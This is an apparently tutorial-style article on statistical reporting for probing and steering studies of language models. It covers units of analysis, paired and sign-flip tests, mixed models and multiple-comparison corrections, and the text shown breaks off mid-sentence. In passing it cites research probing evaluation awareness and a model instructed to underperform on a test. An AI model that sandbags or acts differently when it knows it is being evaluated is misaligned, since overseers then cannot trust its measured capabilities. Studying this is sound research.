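# Reporting standards and statistical validity for steering and probing studies of language models

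## What probing and steering studies measure, and what a transfer claim asserts

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In doing so, it produces many intermediate values, called activations. In a probing study, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive. In a steering study, they add a vector to the activations while the model runs and measure how the output changes. Neither technique changes the model's weights, and both take little compute. Safety researchers use them to look for signs of deception or to push a model towards truthful answers.

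Probing and steering studies usually cover a few models and datasets, but readers want to know whether the results hold for others. A transfer claim is a claim that a probe, vector or method works on tasks, datasets or models other than those it came from. It needs its own evidence, and the amount of evidence depends on how many tasks or models the researchers tried, which is often far fewer than the number of test questions.

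### Activations, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector of numbers, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream for a given token and layer as the token's embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096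 numbers per token.

Anyone who probes or steers a model has to choose a layer and a token position. Sadeghi and Becker used the last token of each text, at a layer a little under halfway through the model. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, averaged over all tokens instead. They built a probe from each of six training sets at each of 80 layers, 480 probes in all, and kept the best layer for each set. The choice of layer and position belongs in the study's report, because the best of 80 layers will look good partly by luck.

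### How researchers train a probe

Braun builds a labelled set of vectors from a few hundred multiple-choice questions. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun makes two copies of each question, appends the letter of the impatient answer to one and the letter of the patient answer to the other, runs the model on both, and records the activations at the letter. The impatient activations get the label 1 and the patient ones get the label 0.

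Logistic regression then looks for one weight per dimension, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. For an activation h it computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

as the probability of label 1, and training adjusts w and b until the labels of the training examples become as probable as possible. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and w·h is the probe's score for an example. Researchers have a reason for keeping the classifier this simple. A nonlinear one, according to *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), could reach high accuracy by way of complicated boundaries that correspond to no interpretable direction in the residual stream.

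A probe's score on its own training data has no value as evidence, because even a linear probe has thousands of weights, often more than there are training examples, and it can then fit any set of labels perfectly. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026), probes separated the training examples without error in every setting but did only modestly better than chance on new questions from GPQA, a difficult science benchmark.

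Some linear probes are fitted without logistic regression. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues subtracted the mean activation for one class from the mean for the other and used the result as w. Readers therefore can't tell from "linear probe" in a paper's title how the probe was fitted.

### How researchers make and apply a steering vector

The commonest steering vector is that same difference of means. For n contrasting pairs of prompts, with activation h⁺ for the copy that shows the target behaviour and h⁻ for the copy that does not,

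v = (1/n) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻).

While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with h + αv. The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction.

Values of α from different papers cannot be compared directly because the papers scale their steering vectors differently. Braun adds the raw vector with α = 1. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues first scale the vector to length 1 and then use α = 5. Sadeghi and Becker multiply by the length of the activation, so their α is a proportion of that length. Stronger steering also disturbs behaviour other than the one being studied, and a direction can score best in a comparison just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at a fixed level of side effects, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated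 sentences.

A direction that works well as a probe may work poorly as a steering vector, so evidence that a probe transfers is no evidence that steering along it will. In the three models Sadeghi and Becker studied, steering along the direction that best detected truthfulness moved the model's answers only 21–64% as far as steering along the difference of means did at the same level of side effects. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues instructed a model to underperform on a test, and steering along their probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy.

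### What the studies measure

*Accuracy* is the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly, or the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A probe's accuracy depends on a threshold, the score above which an example counts as positive. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues tuned the threshold on one dataset and kept it for all the others, so poor accuracy on a new dataset can result from either a bad direction or a misplaced threshold.

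*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The best-generalising probe of Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, which separates test prompts from real use, reached 0.816, while random directions gave 0.517. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives the formula for scores that follow a bell curve within each class: AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the class means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 1 gives 0.76 and a distance of 3 gives 0.98. Beyond that, even large changes in separation barely change AUROC.

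Steering studies that use multiple-choice questions usually measure how much steering changes the logit difference, which is the logit of the wanted answer minus that of the unwanted one. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A rise in the difference from −0.5 to +0.5 lifts the wanted answer from 38% to 62% of the two answers' combined probability. A rise from −3 to −2 is equally large in logits but lifts the wanted answer only from 5% to 12%, so the unwanted answer remains more likely. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) compute the average logit difference at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and +1.5, fit a straight line and use its slope as their measure, which they call steerability.

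*A judge's score* is a grade given by a second language model, used when the output is free text and no single token holds the answer. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues planted a hint at a wrong answer in each question and had a judge model decide whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. They took the number of texts that gained a mention under steering, subtracted the number that lost one, and divided by the total. If 30 texts in 100 gain a mention and 20 lose one, the result is +0.10, whereas counting only the gains would give 0.30. The judge's mistakes also affect the result.

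### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest transfer claim is that the result holds for *new items from the same dataset*. Braun built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others from the same dataset. This rules out memorised questions as the explanation, but the vector may still capture a pattern in the dataset, such as a fixed answer format, rather than the behaviour.

A claim that a vector transfers to new prompt wordings needs to be tested on prompts worded differently from those used to extract it. Tan and colleagues extracted vectors from plain prompts and applied them to prompts with added instructions that encourage or discourage the behaviour. They also applied vectors extracted under one set of instructions to prompts with an opposing set. Steering tended to work well on the same datasets in the original and new wordings, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in one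 model and 0.69 in the other, although the effects were weaker on average in the new wordings. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) varied the template itself, with eight wordings for each of 12 tasks.

*New datasets or tasks* change the content as well as the wording. Ying and colleagues describe probes as notoriously brittle, often failing on closely related datasets. Steering has the same difficulty. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) built vectors for traits of writing style in one setting and used them in summarisation and email writing. Second-person narration carried over poorly, while a tweet-like style came out more strongly than in the original setting, and an average over traits would have hidden both results.

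The strongest claim concerns *new models*, which differ in architecture, size and training data. The order of the four claims is only a rough guide to how much they assert, since success at one level does not guarantee success at the levels below it. In the largest model that Nguyen, Cox and colleagues tested, Gemma-3 12B, a vector from one dataset worked about as well on another dataset as that dataset's own vector. In the smallest, Gemma-3 4B, steering had almost no effect on any dataset, so the claim about datasets held within one model but the claim about models failed.

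### Three things that go by the name of transfer

Papers also differ in what they carry to the new setting.

Some transfer claims concern *a fixed probe or vector*, reused unchanged in a new context within the same model. The natural baseline is the native result, which is what a probe or vector built in the new context achieves there. Tan and colleagues divide the steerability of the borrowed vector by that of the native one. This ratio is unreliable when the native steerability is near zero, because small changes in either value can then change the ratio greatly, so they drop cases with a native steerability below 0.25. Transfer accuracy is also meaningless when a probe performs at or below chance in its original context. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes in 17 languages and applied each to the other 16, but four of the probes were at or below chance in their own language.

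For steering, it is less essential that a vector work on its source dataset. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues found that in Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from two datasets where steering had no effect still worked on a third. Discarding those vectors because they had no effect on their source datasets would have hidden this transfer.

Between models, reuse in this form is normally impossible, because the activations have different dimensions and the same direction means different things. Researchers instead use *a mapped probe or vector*. For a vector, they run both models on the same texts and fit a linear map from model A's activations to model B's. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses such a map to transfer a vector from a small model to a larger one. A probe requires a map from B to A, because B's activations must be mapped into A's space before A's probe can score them. This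 is equivalent to applying a probe directly in B whose weights are the transpose of the B-to-A map times A's weights.

Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering vectors between three models. The mapped probes kept 81–91% of the native probe's AUROC above chance, and the mapped vectors kept 44–93% of the native steering effect. Part of the gap between probes and vectors arises because AUROC cannot exceed 1. Measured in standard deviations of separation, the mapped probes kept only 65–79%. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a similar ratio for vectors that make a model answer in a given language, and the vectors worked well for some languages but not for others. Its plot cuts the ratio off at 0 and 1, so a mapped vector that steers the wrong way looks the same as one that does nothing.

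A transfer claim can also be about a method that is refitted in each new setting. No vector or probe is reused. Researchers repeat the recipe with fresh training data on every dataset or model, and claim that the recipe works. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues call this "efficacy generalization", and use "transfer generalization" for a vector built elsewhere. The claim covers every detail of the recipe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.814 for linear probes trained with the researchers' own software on a collection of public datasets, and a median of 0.944 for logistic-regression results taken from earlier work on those datasets. Both are linear classifiers, and a reader who knew only that could not tell which figure to expect on a new dataset.

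### The statistical terms

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Suppose steering moves 15 of 20 answers in the intended direction. If each answer were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4 times in 100, so p is about 0.04. By convention, researchers call values below 0.05 statistically significant, but a larger value does not show that the effect is zero.

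A *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the quantity being estimated. If a probe classifies 160 of 200 items correctly, its accuracy is 80% and the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value, provided the method's assumptions hold.

The *effect size* is how large the difference is, and it is separate from whether the difference is significant. When steering takes a model from 50% to 58% correct, the effect size is 8 percentage points, whether the researchers tested 50 questions or 50,000.

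*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If a probe's true accuracy is 60% and guessing gives 50%, a test on 200 independent items has roughly an 80% chance of a significant result. With 50 items, the chance falls to about a quarter.

*Cross-validation* uses every item for both training and testing, but never in the same round. In the five-fold version, the researcher divides 200 items into five parts of 40, trains on 160, tests on the remaining 40, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* used it at every layer and kept the layer with the highest average AUROC. Test items are new to the probe only if the training parts contain no near-copies of them.

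### An example with 8,000 measurements

Suppose researchers test one method on 5 models and 8 datasets of 200 items each. They refit it for each of the 40 combinations of model and dataset and measure its effect on every item, which gives 8,000 measurements. A significance test that treats these measurements as independent will find almost any difference significant. They aren't independent, because items from the same dataset resemble each other, as do results from the same model. The study still has only 8 datasets and 5 models, and adding items to each dataset is no substitute for testing more datasets.

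| The result holds for | What the study must vary | Cases in the example |
|---|---|---|
| new items from the same dataset | items | 200 per model and dataset |
| new prompt wordings | wordings | 1 per dataset, if each uses a single template |
| new datasets or tasks | datasets | 8 |
| new models | models | 5, or fewer separate families |

In real studies, the same language or model appears in several pairs. *The Score Is Not the Structure* covers 17 languages, which form 272 ordered pairs, and each language appears in 32 of them. Sadeghi and Becker report 12 results for transfer between models, from six ordered pairs and two concepts. They state that these results are not independent because all 12 come from the same three models.

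## Statistical theory: the unit of analysis and the significance test

A significance test compares an observed effect with the variation that chance alone would produce. The unit of analysis, which is what the researcher counts as one independent observation, determines which chance variation the test accounts for. If the unit is the item, such as one test question, the test accounts for variation from sampling questions but not from choosing datasets or models. A claim about new models therefore needs a test with the model as its unit, however many questions each model answered.

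In psychology, Clark (1973) named this problem the "language-as-fixed-effect" fallacy. Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025) retell his example in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*. Two researchers test the same hypothesis, each with 20 words of their own choosing, and get significant results that contradict each other because each treated 20 words as the whole language. A steering study that tests 5 models and draws conclusions about language models in general can make the same mistake.

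### What 8,000 measurements are worth

Measurements from the same cluster, such as one dataset run on one model, resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, and it equals the correlation between two measurements from the same cluster. If m measurements each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

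(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

because the variance of their sum contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of measurements by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent measurements that would be equally informative.

In the running example, 5 models and 8 datasets form 40 cells of 200 items each. Even a ρ of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the 8,000 measurements carry about as much information as 730 independent ones. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is √10.95 = 3.3 times what it would be if all 8,000 were independent. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for evaluation statistics, cites a similar factor from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which found that standard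 errors can more than triple after adjusting for repeated answers to the same item.

Adding more items barely helps. With 2,000 items per cell, the study would have 80,000 measurements, equivalent to about 792 independent ones. That equivalent number can't exceed 40/0.05 = 800, however many items are added.

Even 730 is too generous for most transfer claims, because it treats the 40 cells as independent although they share models and datasets. Suppose the effect of steering on a single item has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, which is about right if steering turns a quarter of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The variance is then 2,500. With ρ = 0.05, 125 of that lies between cells. Say that 50 comes from differences between models, 50 from differences between datasets and 25 from particular combinations of the two. The variance of the overall average is

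50/5 + 50/8 + 25/40 + 2,375/8,000 ≈ 17.2,

and the standard error is its square root, 4.1 points. An average gain of 5 points looks very different depending on what the researcher treats as independent:

| Treated as independent | Standard error (points) | A 5-point gain, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 measurements | 0.56 | 8.9 |
| 40 cells | 1.85 | 2.7 |
| 5 models and 8 datasets | 4.1 | 1.2 |

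Differences between models contribute 10 of the 17.2 in the variance of the estimate. Testing ten times as many items would leave the standard error at 4.1, but testing 10 models instead of 5 would lower it to 3.4. For a claim about models in general, the relevant sample size is the number of models, which is 5.

If the researchers make only the narrower claim that steering works on new items from these 8 datasets in these 5 models, differences between models and datasets no longer contribute sampling error, and their terms drop out. The relevant count is then 1,600, the number of distinct items, since all five models answer the same ones. Zhu and Wang (2026) take this approach in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, a study protocol that has no results yet. They plan 47,520 runs, in which three models each answer 240 items under 66 conditions, and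 they cluster each model's answers by item. They note that "Checkpoints and languages are not probability samples" and limit their conclusions to the models and languages on their list.

One objection to using the model as the unit of analysis is that researchers don't draw models at random. They take the open models that fit on their hardware, often several from one family, so a p-value over five models refers to a population that nobody has defined. Counting items instead does not solve this problem, because 8,000 answers from five hand-picked models provide no more evidence about other models than a sample of five does. The lack of random sampling is a reason to report every model separately and to treat a significant result across models as a minimum requirement for a general claim.

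### Tests on items

When a claim is about new items from one dataset in one model, each item has two results, one without steering and one with it. *McNemar's test* uses only the items where the answer changes between right and wrong. Suppose a model gets 100 of 200 questions right, and steering corrects 30 wrong answers and makes 15 right answers wrong. If steering had no real effect, each of the 45 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 15 would be 0.036. A test that ignored the pairing would compare 100 of 200 with 115 of 200, as if they came from different questions, and give p = 0.13. McNemar's test can also compare two probes, using only the items that exactly one of them classifies correctly.

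When the outcome is a score, such as a logit difference, a *paired permutation test* does the same job. The researcher

- computes the steered score minus the unsteered score for each item, and averages these differences;
- flips the sign of each difference at random, as if the labels "steered" and "unsteered" were arbitrary, and averages again;
- repeats the flipping, say 10,000 times;
- takes as the p-value the share of averages at least as far from zero as the real one, with the real one included in the count.

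Both tests assume that the items are independent. If a dataset holds ten paraphrases of each of 20 questions, the ten signs for each question have to flip together, and the sample size is 20.

Both tests also treat the probe or vector as fixed. Another training sample or random seed would have produced a different one, and a test on items doesn't measure that variation. Benito-Santos and colleagues cite Reimers and Gurevych (2017), who found that a favorable seed added about 1% to the score of systems that find names in text, enough to make a mediocre system look like the best one.

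### The cluster bootstrap

When items come in many groups, researchers can get a confidence interval by resampling the groups. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) give a good example in *Don't Ask*. They asked eight models to rate their own happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with probes for the same states. Each model held one ten-turn conversation on each of 100 topics, for a total of 8,000 responses.

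Martorell and Bianchi computed many of their 95% intervals by resampling topics. They drew 100 topics with replacement, kept every turn of each drawn conversation, and recomputed the quantity of interest. They usually repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They used the same drawn topics for all eight models, because a topic such as a rejected job application may shift every model's scores at once.

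The cluster bootstrap needs many independent clusters. With 100 topics, its interval for a simple average is within about 2% of the width that a t-test would give. With 5 models, it is about 37% too narrow, because five values underestimate the spread and the bootstrap doesn't correct for that. Resampling models is therefore a poor way to support a claim about models in general. Resampling only one kind of cluster when two matter can also make intervals too narrow, as happened in research on online experiments that Zhu and Wang cite.

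### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect and, at the same time, how much the effect varies between models, datasets and items. For the running example, with the effect of steering on each item as the outcome, the equation is

effect = β + (model) + (dataset) + (model × dataset) + (item) + error.

Here β is the average effect. Each term in brackets is a random effect, a deviation the researcher assumes comes from a bell curve centred on zero. The software estimates the width of each curve. The effects of model and dataset are crossed because the researcher tests every model on every dataset. The standard error of β then contains the same kinds of terms as the sum of 17.2 above.

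Some researchers instead analyse the raw outcomes with steering as a predictor, using a logistic mixed model if each outcome is either right or wrong. They must then include a random slope, which lets the effect of steering differ between language models. A random intercept alone allows some language models to be better at the task than others, but treats the effect of steering as the same for all of them. If the effect does vary, its standard error will be too small.

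The choice of random effects limits what a study can claim, as Martorell and Bianchi's mixed model shows. They predict the rating from the turn number and the probe score, with separate coefficients for each of the eight models and random effects for topic and conversation. Because this treats the topics, but not the models, as a sample, they write that "Means across the eight models are inferences about these models". Before the rating question, for instance, the happiness rating had a positive association with its own probe in all eight models, between 0.05 and 0.18 standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of probe score. This result applies to these eight models on conversations of this kind, and extending it to other models would rest on eight values from three model families.

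Benito-Santos and colleagues recommend mixed models especially for studies with few models. Their case study compares English and Spanish models at detecting sexist posts, across three tasks and two scoring methods, with one model per language for each of three architectures. Separate t-tests would require six comparisons, one for each combination of task and scoring method, raising the chance of at least one false positive to about 27%. Each test would have only 2 degrees of freedom, the number of independent values left for estimating the spread, and would need a t of 4.3 for significance instead of the usual 1.96. They argue that averaging over the conditions first discards legitimate variation and reduces statistical power.

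The case for mixed models is strongest for questions about the conditions themselves, such as whether the language gap depends on the task, and for studies with missing cells. It is weaker for the overall effect in a balanced study. In the running example, with the datasets taken as fixed, a mixed model with random effects for the five language models gives the same answer as a t-test on five averages, one per model. The variation between models is still estimated from only five of them, so the estimate is very uncertain, and software that tests β against a normal distribution will give p-values that are too small. A t distribution with about 4 degrees of freedom is more suitable.

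### Tests on one average per dataset or model

The simplest way to match the test to the claim is to reduce the data to one number per unit. For a claim about models, the researcher averages each model's results over all items and datasets, which leaves five numbers in the running example.

The *t-test* divides the mean of these numbers by its standard error, s/√k, where s is their standard deviation and k is how many there are. Suppose the five gains are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points. The mean is 5, the standard deviation 1.58 and the standard error 0.71, so t = 7.1 with 4 degrees of freedom and p is about 0.002. This p-value assumes that the gains are independent draws from a normal distribution, and five gains are far too few to check whether the distribution is normal.

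The *sign-flip test* assumes only that, without a real effect, each gain is as likely to be negative as positive, which is a weaker assumption than a bell curve. It is the paired permutation test with models in place of items. Five gains can take 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. If all five are positive, only the all-negative pattern gives an average as far from zero, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. This is the smallest value possible with five models, so a two-sided test cannot reach the 0.05 level however large the gains are. With six models, the smallest possible value is 2/64 = 0.031.

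The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* works in the same way but first replaces the sizes of the gains with their ranks, so that one huge gain cannot dominate the result. Its smallest attainable p-values are the same:

| Units, all with a gain | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |
| 12 | 0.0005 |

A one-sided test halves the sign-flip test's smallest possible p-values, to 0.031 for five models, but researchers can use it only if they chose the direction before seeing the data. The t-test has no such lower limit. When it gives 0.002 on five models and the sign-flip test gives 0.0625, the difference comes entirely from the t-test's assumption of normality. Researchers who test only five models should state that number and report all five results.

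Related units provide less independent evidence. Three of Martorell and Bianchi's eight models are versions of LLaMA and four are versions of Gemma. The smallest p-value possible in a sign-flip test is 0.0078 if each model is treated as a unit, but 0.25 if each of the three model families is.

### The same question with trials or languages as the unit

Two steering papers from 2026 tested whether a method works across languages, but they used different units of analysis. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors built from English words with vectors built from words in 11 languages, both meant to make a model's text more positive or negative. A trial succeeded if the text had the intended sentiment and stayed in the right language.

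For the four languages with a medium amount of training data, the multilingual vector succeeded in 71.83% of trials in Gemma-3 and the English vector in 69.33%. Laurent and colleagues pooled 8,000 trials for each vector and ran a z-test, which divides the difference by its standard error, assuming the trials are independent. The result was z = 3.47 and p = 0.0005.

The trials were not independent. They came from 1,000 English prompts on 100 topics, translated into each language and run once for each target sentiment, so every prompt appears eight times per vector. Treating such trials as independent tends to make p-values too small. The test also does not account for both vectors running on the same prompts, an omission that usually makes p-values too large. Readers cannot tell from the totals alone which error is bigger.

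The choice of unit matters more, because the paper's claim is about languages. The multilingual vector gained 6.0 points in Basque and 4.5 in Icelandic but lost 0.2 in Estonian and 0.3 in Indonesian. A t-test on these four numbers gives t = 1.55 and p = 0.22, and a sign-flip test gives p = 0.5. In the other two models, the z-tests gave p-values of 0.0001 and 0.04, while t-tests on the four languages give 0.14 and 0.31. If the trials are close to independent, the gains in Basque and Icelandic are too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. The data support the claim that the multilingual vector helps in some of these languages, but four languages are too few to tell whether it helps in such languages generally.

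Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, used the language as the unit of analysis. They gave models worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. For each language, they steered with the difference of means between parallel texts in that language and in English. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 61.0% to 66.3% on average over 12 languages and three random seeds. They averaged each language's gain over the seeds and ran a t-test on the 12 gains. The mean gain was 5.29 points with a standard deviation of 1.62, so t = 11.3 and p < 0.001. All 12 average gains were positive, so an exact sign-flip or Wilcoxon test gives its smallest possible p-value for 12 languages, 0.0005.

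This is much better evidence for a claim about languages, but the t-test doesn't account for the choice of questions. All 12 languages use translations of the same 84 test questions. If steering happens to suit those questions, all 12 gains rise together, and the spread between languages doesn't reflect it. Kirtane and Huang also computed an interval with a bootstrap that resamples languages, seeds and questions. It runs from 3.04 to 7.77 points, while an interval from the t-test would run from about 4.3 to 6.3, less than half as wide. The bootstrap interval is the better guide to the gain to expect on another set of questions.

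The languages are not fully independent either. In Kirtane and Huang's own analysis, the Catalan and Galician vectors are almost parallel, and the Catalan vector worked nearly as well on Galician as the Galician vector did. The test also covers only one model. The paper reports average gains in two others, but a sign-flip test across three models cannot give a p-value below 0.25.

### Many layers, strengths and tasks

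A study that runs many tests will find some significant results by luck. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues built 480 probes. If 480 probes were all no better than chance, about 24 would still appear significant at the 0.05 level.

*Holm's method* limits the chance of any false positive in a family of tests. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Only the p-values before it count as significant. The method is valid whether or not the tests are independent.

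The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. With m tests, the researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/m, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/m and so on, finds the largest p-value that is below its limit, and declares it and all smaller ones significant. This suits a search for promising layers, where a few false positives do little harm. Its standard form requires the tests to be independent or positively related.

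Laurent and colleagues ran nine z-tests, for three models and three groups of languages, and marked five as significant at the 0.05 level. The five p-values are 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.0194, 0.0255 and 0.0429. Under Holm's method, the limits for the first three are 0.0056, 0.0063 and 0.0071, so only the first two results remain significant. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the limits for the five are 0.0056, 0.0111, 0.0167, 0.0222 and 0.0278, and the same two remain significant. If the third p-value had been 0.015, it would have been significant under Benjamini-Hochberg but not under Holm's method.

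Because neighbouring layers give almost the same result, Holm's method is stricter than it needs to be. A *permutation test on the maximum* accounts for this similarity. To test steering at 32 layers, the researcher flips the signs of the items at random, using the same flips for every layer, then computes the test statistic at each layer and records only the largest. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the maximum tends to be when steering has no effect at any layer. A layer counts as significant if its real statistic exceeds 95% of these maxima. For a probe, the researcher shuffles the training labels, retrains at every layer and records the best score each time. Zhu and Wang plan to use Holm's correction across their five main hypotheses, and a limit based on the maximum to cover all the individual comparisons within them at once.

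All corrections for multiple comparisons depend on which tests belong to the family. A researcher who treats each layer as a separate family corrects for nothing. Martorell and Bianchi include a table that lists the test and correction family for every significance marker in their main figures. One family, for example, contains all 32 combinations of model and concept.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can also lower the significance threshold below the smallest p-value a test can produce. A sign-flip test on six models cannot produce a p-value below 0.031, but with two hypotheses Holm's method requires 0.025 for the first, so neither can be significant. With eight datasets, the test can still reach significance after correction for up to six hypotheses.

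Researchers who choose the layer and strength on separate data do not need to correct for the number of settings they tried. Kirtane and Huang searched 96 settings for each language, combining six layers, four strengths and four sets of token positions. They chose on 83 validation questions and reported accuracy on the 84 test questions, so the search does not inflate the final p-value. Laurent and colleagues instead report each vector's success rate at whichever of three sets of layers gave the highest rate, and the z-test does not correct for this selection.

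### Showing that a vector transfers as well as the native one

Researchers often compare a borrowed vector with the native one, find no significant difference, and conclude that the two work equally well. This does not follow, because a small or noisy study can yield no significant difference even when the true difference is large.

For example, Kirtane and Huang tested whether steering vectors transfer between tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, across nine languages, MGSM accuracy was 71.7% without steering, 74.3% with vectors built on MGSM and 72.2% with vectors built on MSVAMP, another set of mathematics problems. Using the MSVAMP vectors thus lost 2.1 of the 2.7 points gained with the MGSM vectors. Yet a t-test on the nine per-language differences between the two sets of vectors gives p = 0.11. A paper could have reported "no significant difference" even though the transfer lost most of the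 effect. Kirtane and Huang did not do this, and they describe transfers that involve MSVAMP as variable.

A claim of equal performance requires an *equivalence test*. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The researcher then computes the 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin. The level is 90% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at 5% each, one to rule out a difference above the upper limit and one to rule out a difference below the lower limit.

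Laurent and colleagues report "equivalence" for Gemma-3 in Javanese, where the two vectors succeeded in 37.9% and 37.8% of trials. Even if all 2,000 trials per vector were independent, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −2.4 to +2.6 points. That interval supports equivalence within 3 points but not within 2, and it includes the 2.5-point average gain that they treat as meaningful in other languages.

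A *non-inferiority test* is enough for most transfer claims, because a borrowed vector that outperforms the native one does not undermine them. The test requires only the lower end of the interval to stay within the margin. A natural margin for steering is half of the native effect, so the claim becomes "the borrowed vector keeps at least half of the native gain".

The vectors that Kirtane and Huang built on XNLI, a benchmark of logical inference between sentences, pass this test on MGSM. Over seven languages in the same model, accuracy was 73.6% without steering, 76.5% with native vectors and 77.0% with borrowed ones. The 90% interval for borrowed minus native runs from −0.8 to +1.8 points, and its lower end is within the margin of 1.4 points, half the native gain. For the MSVAMP vectors the interval runs from −4.3 to +0.1. Its lower end is far outside the margin of 1.3, and the data are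 compatible with losing the entire native gain. Both intervals treat languages as the unit of analysis, so they still depend on one model and on test questions that all the languages share.

The native gain is an estimate, so a margin defined as a share of it is also subject to error. Researchers can account for this by subtracting half the native gain from the borrowed gain for each unit and testing whether the average difference is above zero. With the XNLI vectors, the difference is positive in all seven languages, which gives a one-sided sign-flip p-value of 1/128, or about 0.008. This method also avoids dividing by a native effect close to zero, the problem that led Tan and colleagues to drop weak cases from their ratios.

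### Which test for which claim

The counts in this table refer to the running example.

| Claim | Unit of analysis | Suitable test | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on new items from one dataset, in one model | item, or group of related items | McNemar's test for right or wrong answers; paired permutation test for scores | 200 |
| Works on new items, in these models and datasets only | item, with all models' answers to it kept together | cluster bootstrap over items within each dataset | 1,600 |
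| Works with new prompt wordings | template | sign-flip test or cluster bootstrap over templates | 1 per dataset, so no test is possible |
| Works on new datasets, in one model | dataset | sign-flip, Wilcoxon or t-test on dataset averages | 8 (smallest sign-flip p = 0.0078) |
| Works in new models, on these datasets | model, or family if models are related | sign-flip, Wilcoxon or t-test on model averages | 5 (smallest sign-flip p = 0.0625) |
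| Works in new models and on new datasets | model and dataset | mixed-effects model with crossed effects | 5 and 8 |
| Works at some layer or strength | as for the underlying claim | permutation test on the maximum, or Holm's method | as above |
| Transfers as well as the native vector | as for the underlying claim | non-inferiority or equivalence test on paired differences, with a margin set in advance | as above |

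## Statistical theory and simulation: how small samples overstate evidence

A valid significance test limits how often a useless probe or steering vector is mistaken for a useful one, but it does not guarantee that the reported effect is close to the true one. In small studies the reported effect tends to be too large, and elementary probability is enough to calculate by how much.

### More dimensions than training examples

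A linear probe for Llama 2-7B-Chat has 4,097 adjustable numbers, including the constant b. Suppose a researcher trains it on 500 activations, as many as Braun used for each vector. Requiring a score of exactly +1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one gives 500 equations, w·h + b = ±1, in 4,097 unknowns. Because there are far more unknowns than equations, a solution exists for any assignment of labels, even a random one, except in unusual cases such as the same activation appearing under both labels.

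Cover (1965) counted how many labellings a linear classifier can fit. With two classes, N points have 2^N possible labellings. If the points lie in d dimensions and have no accidental alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane, the number of labellings that a linear classifier can fit is

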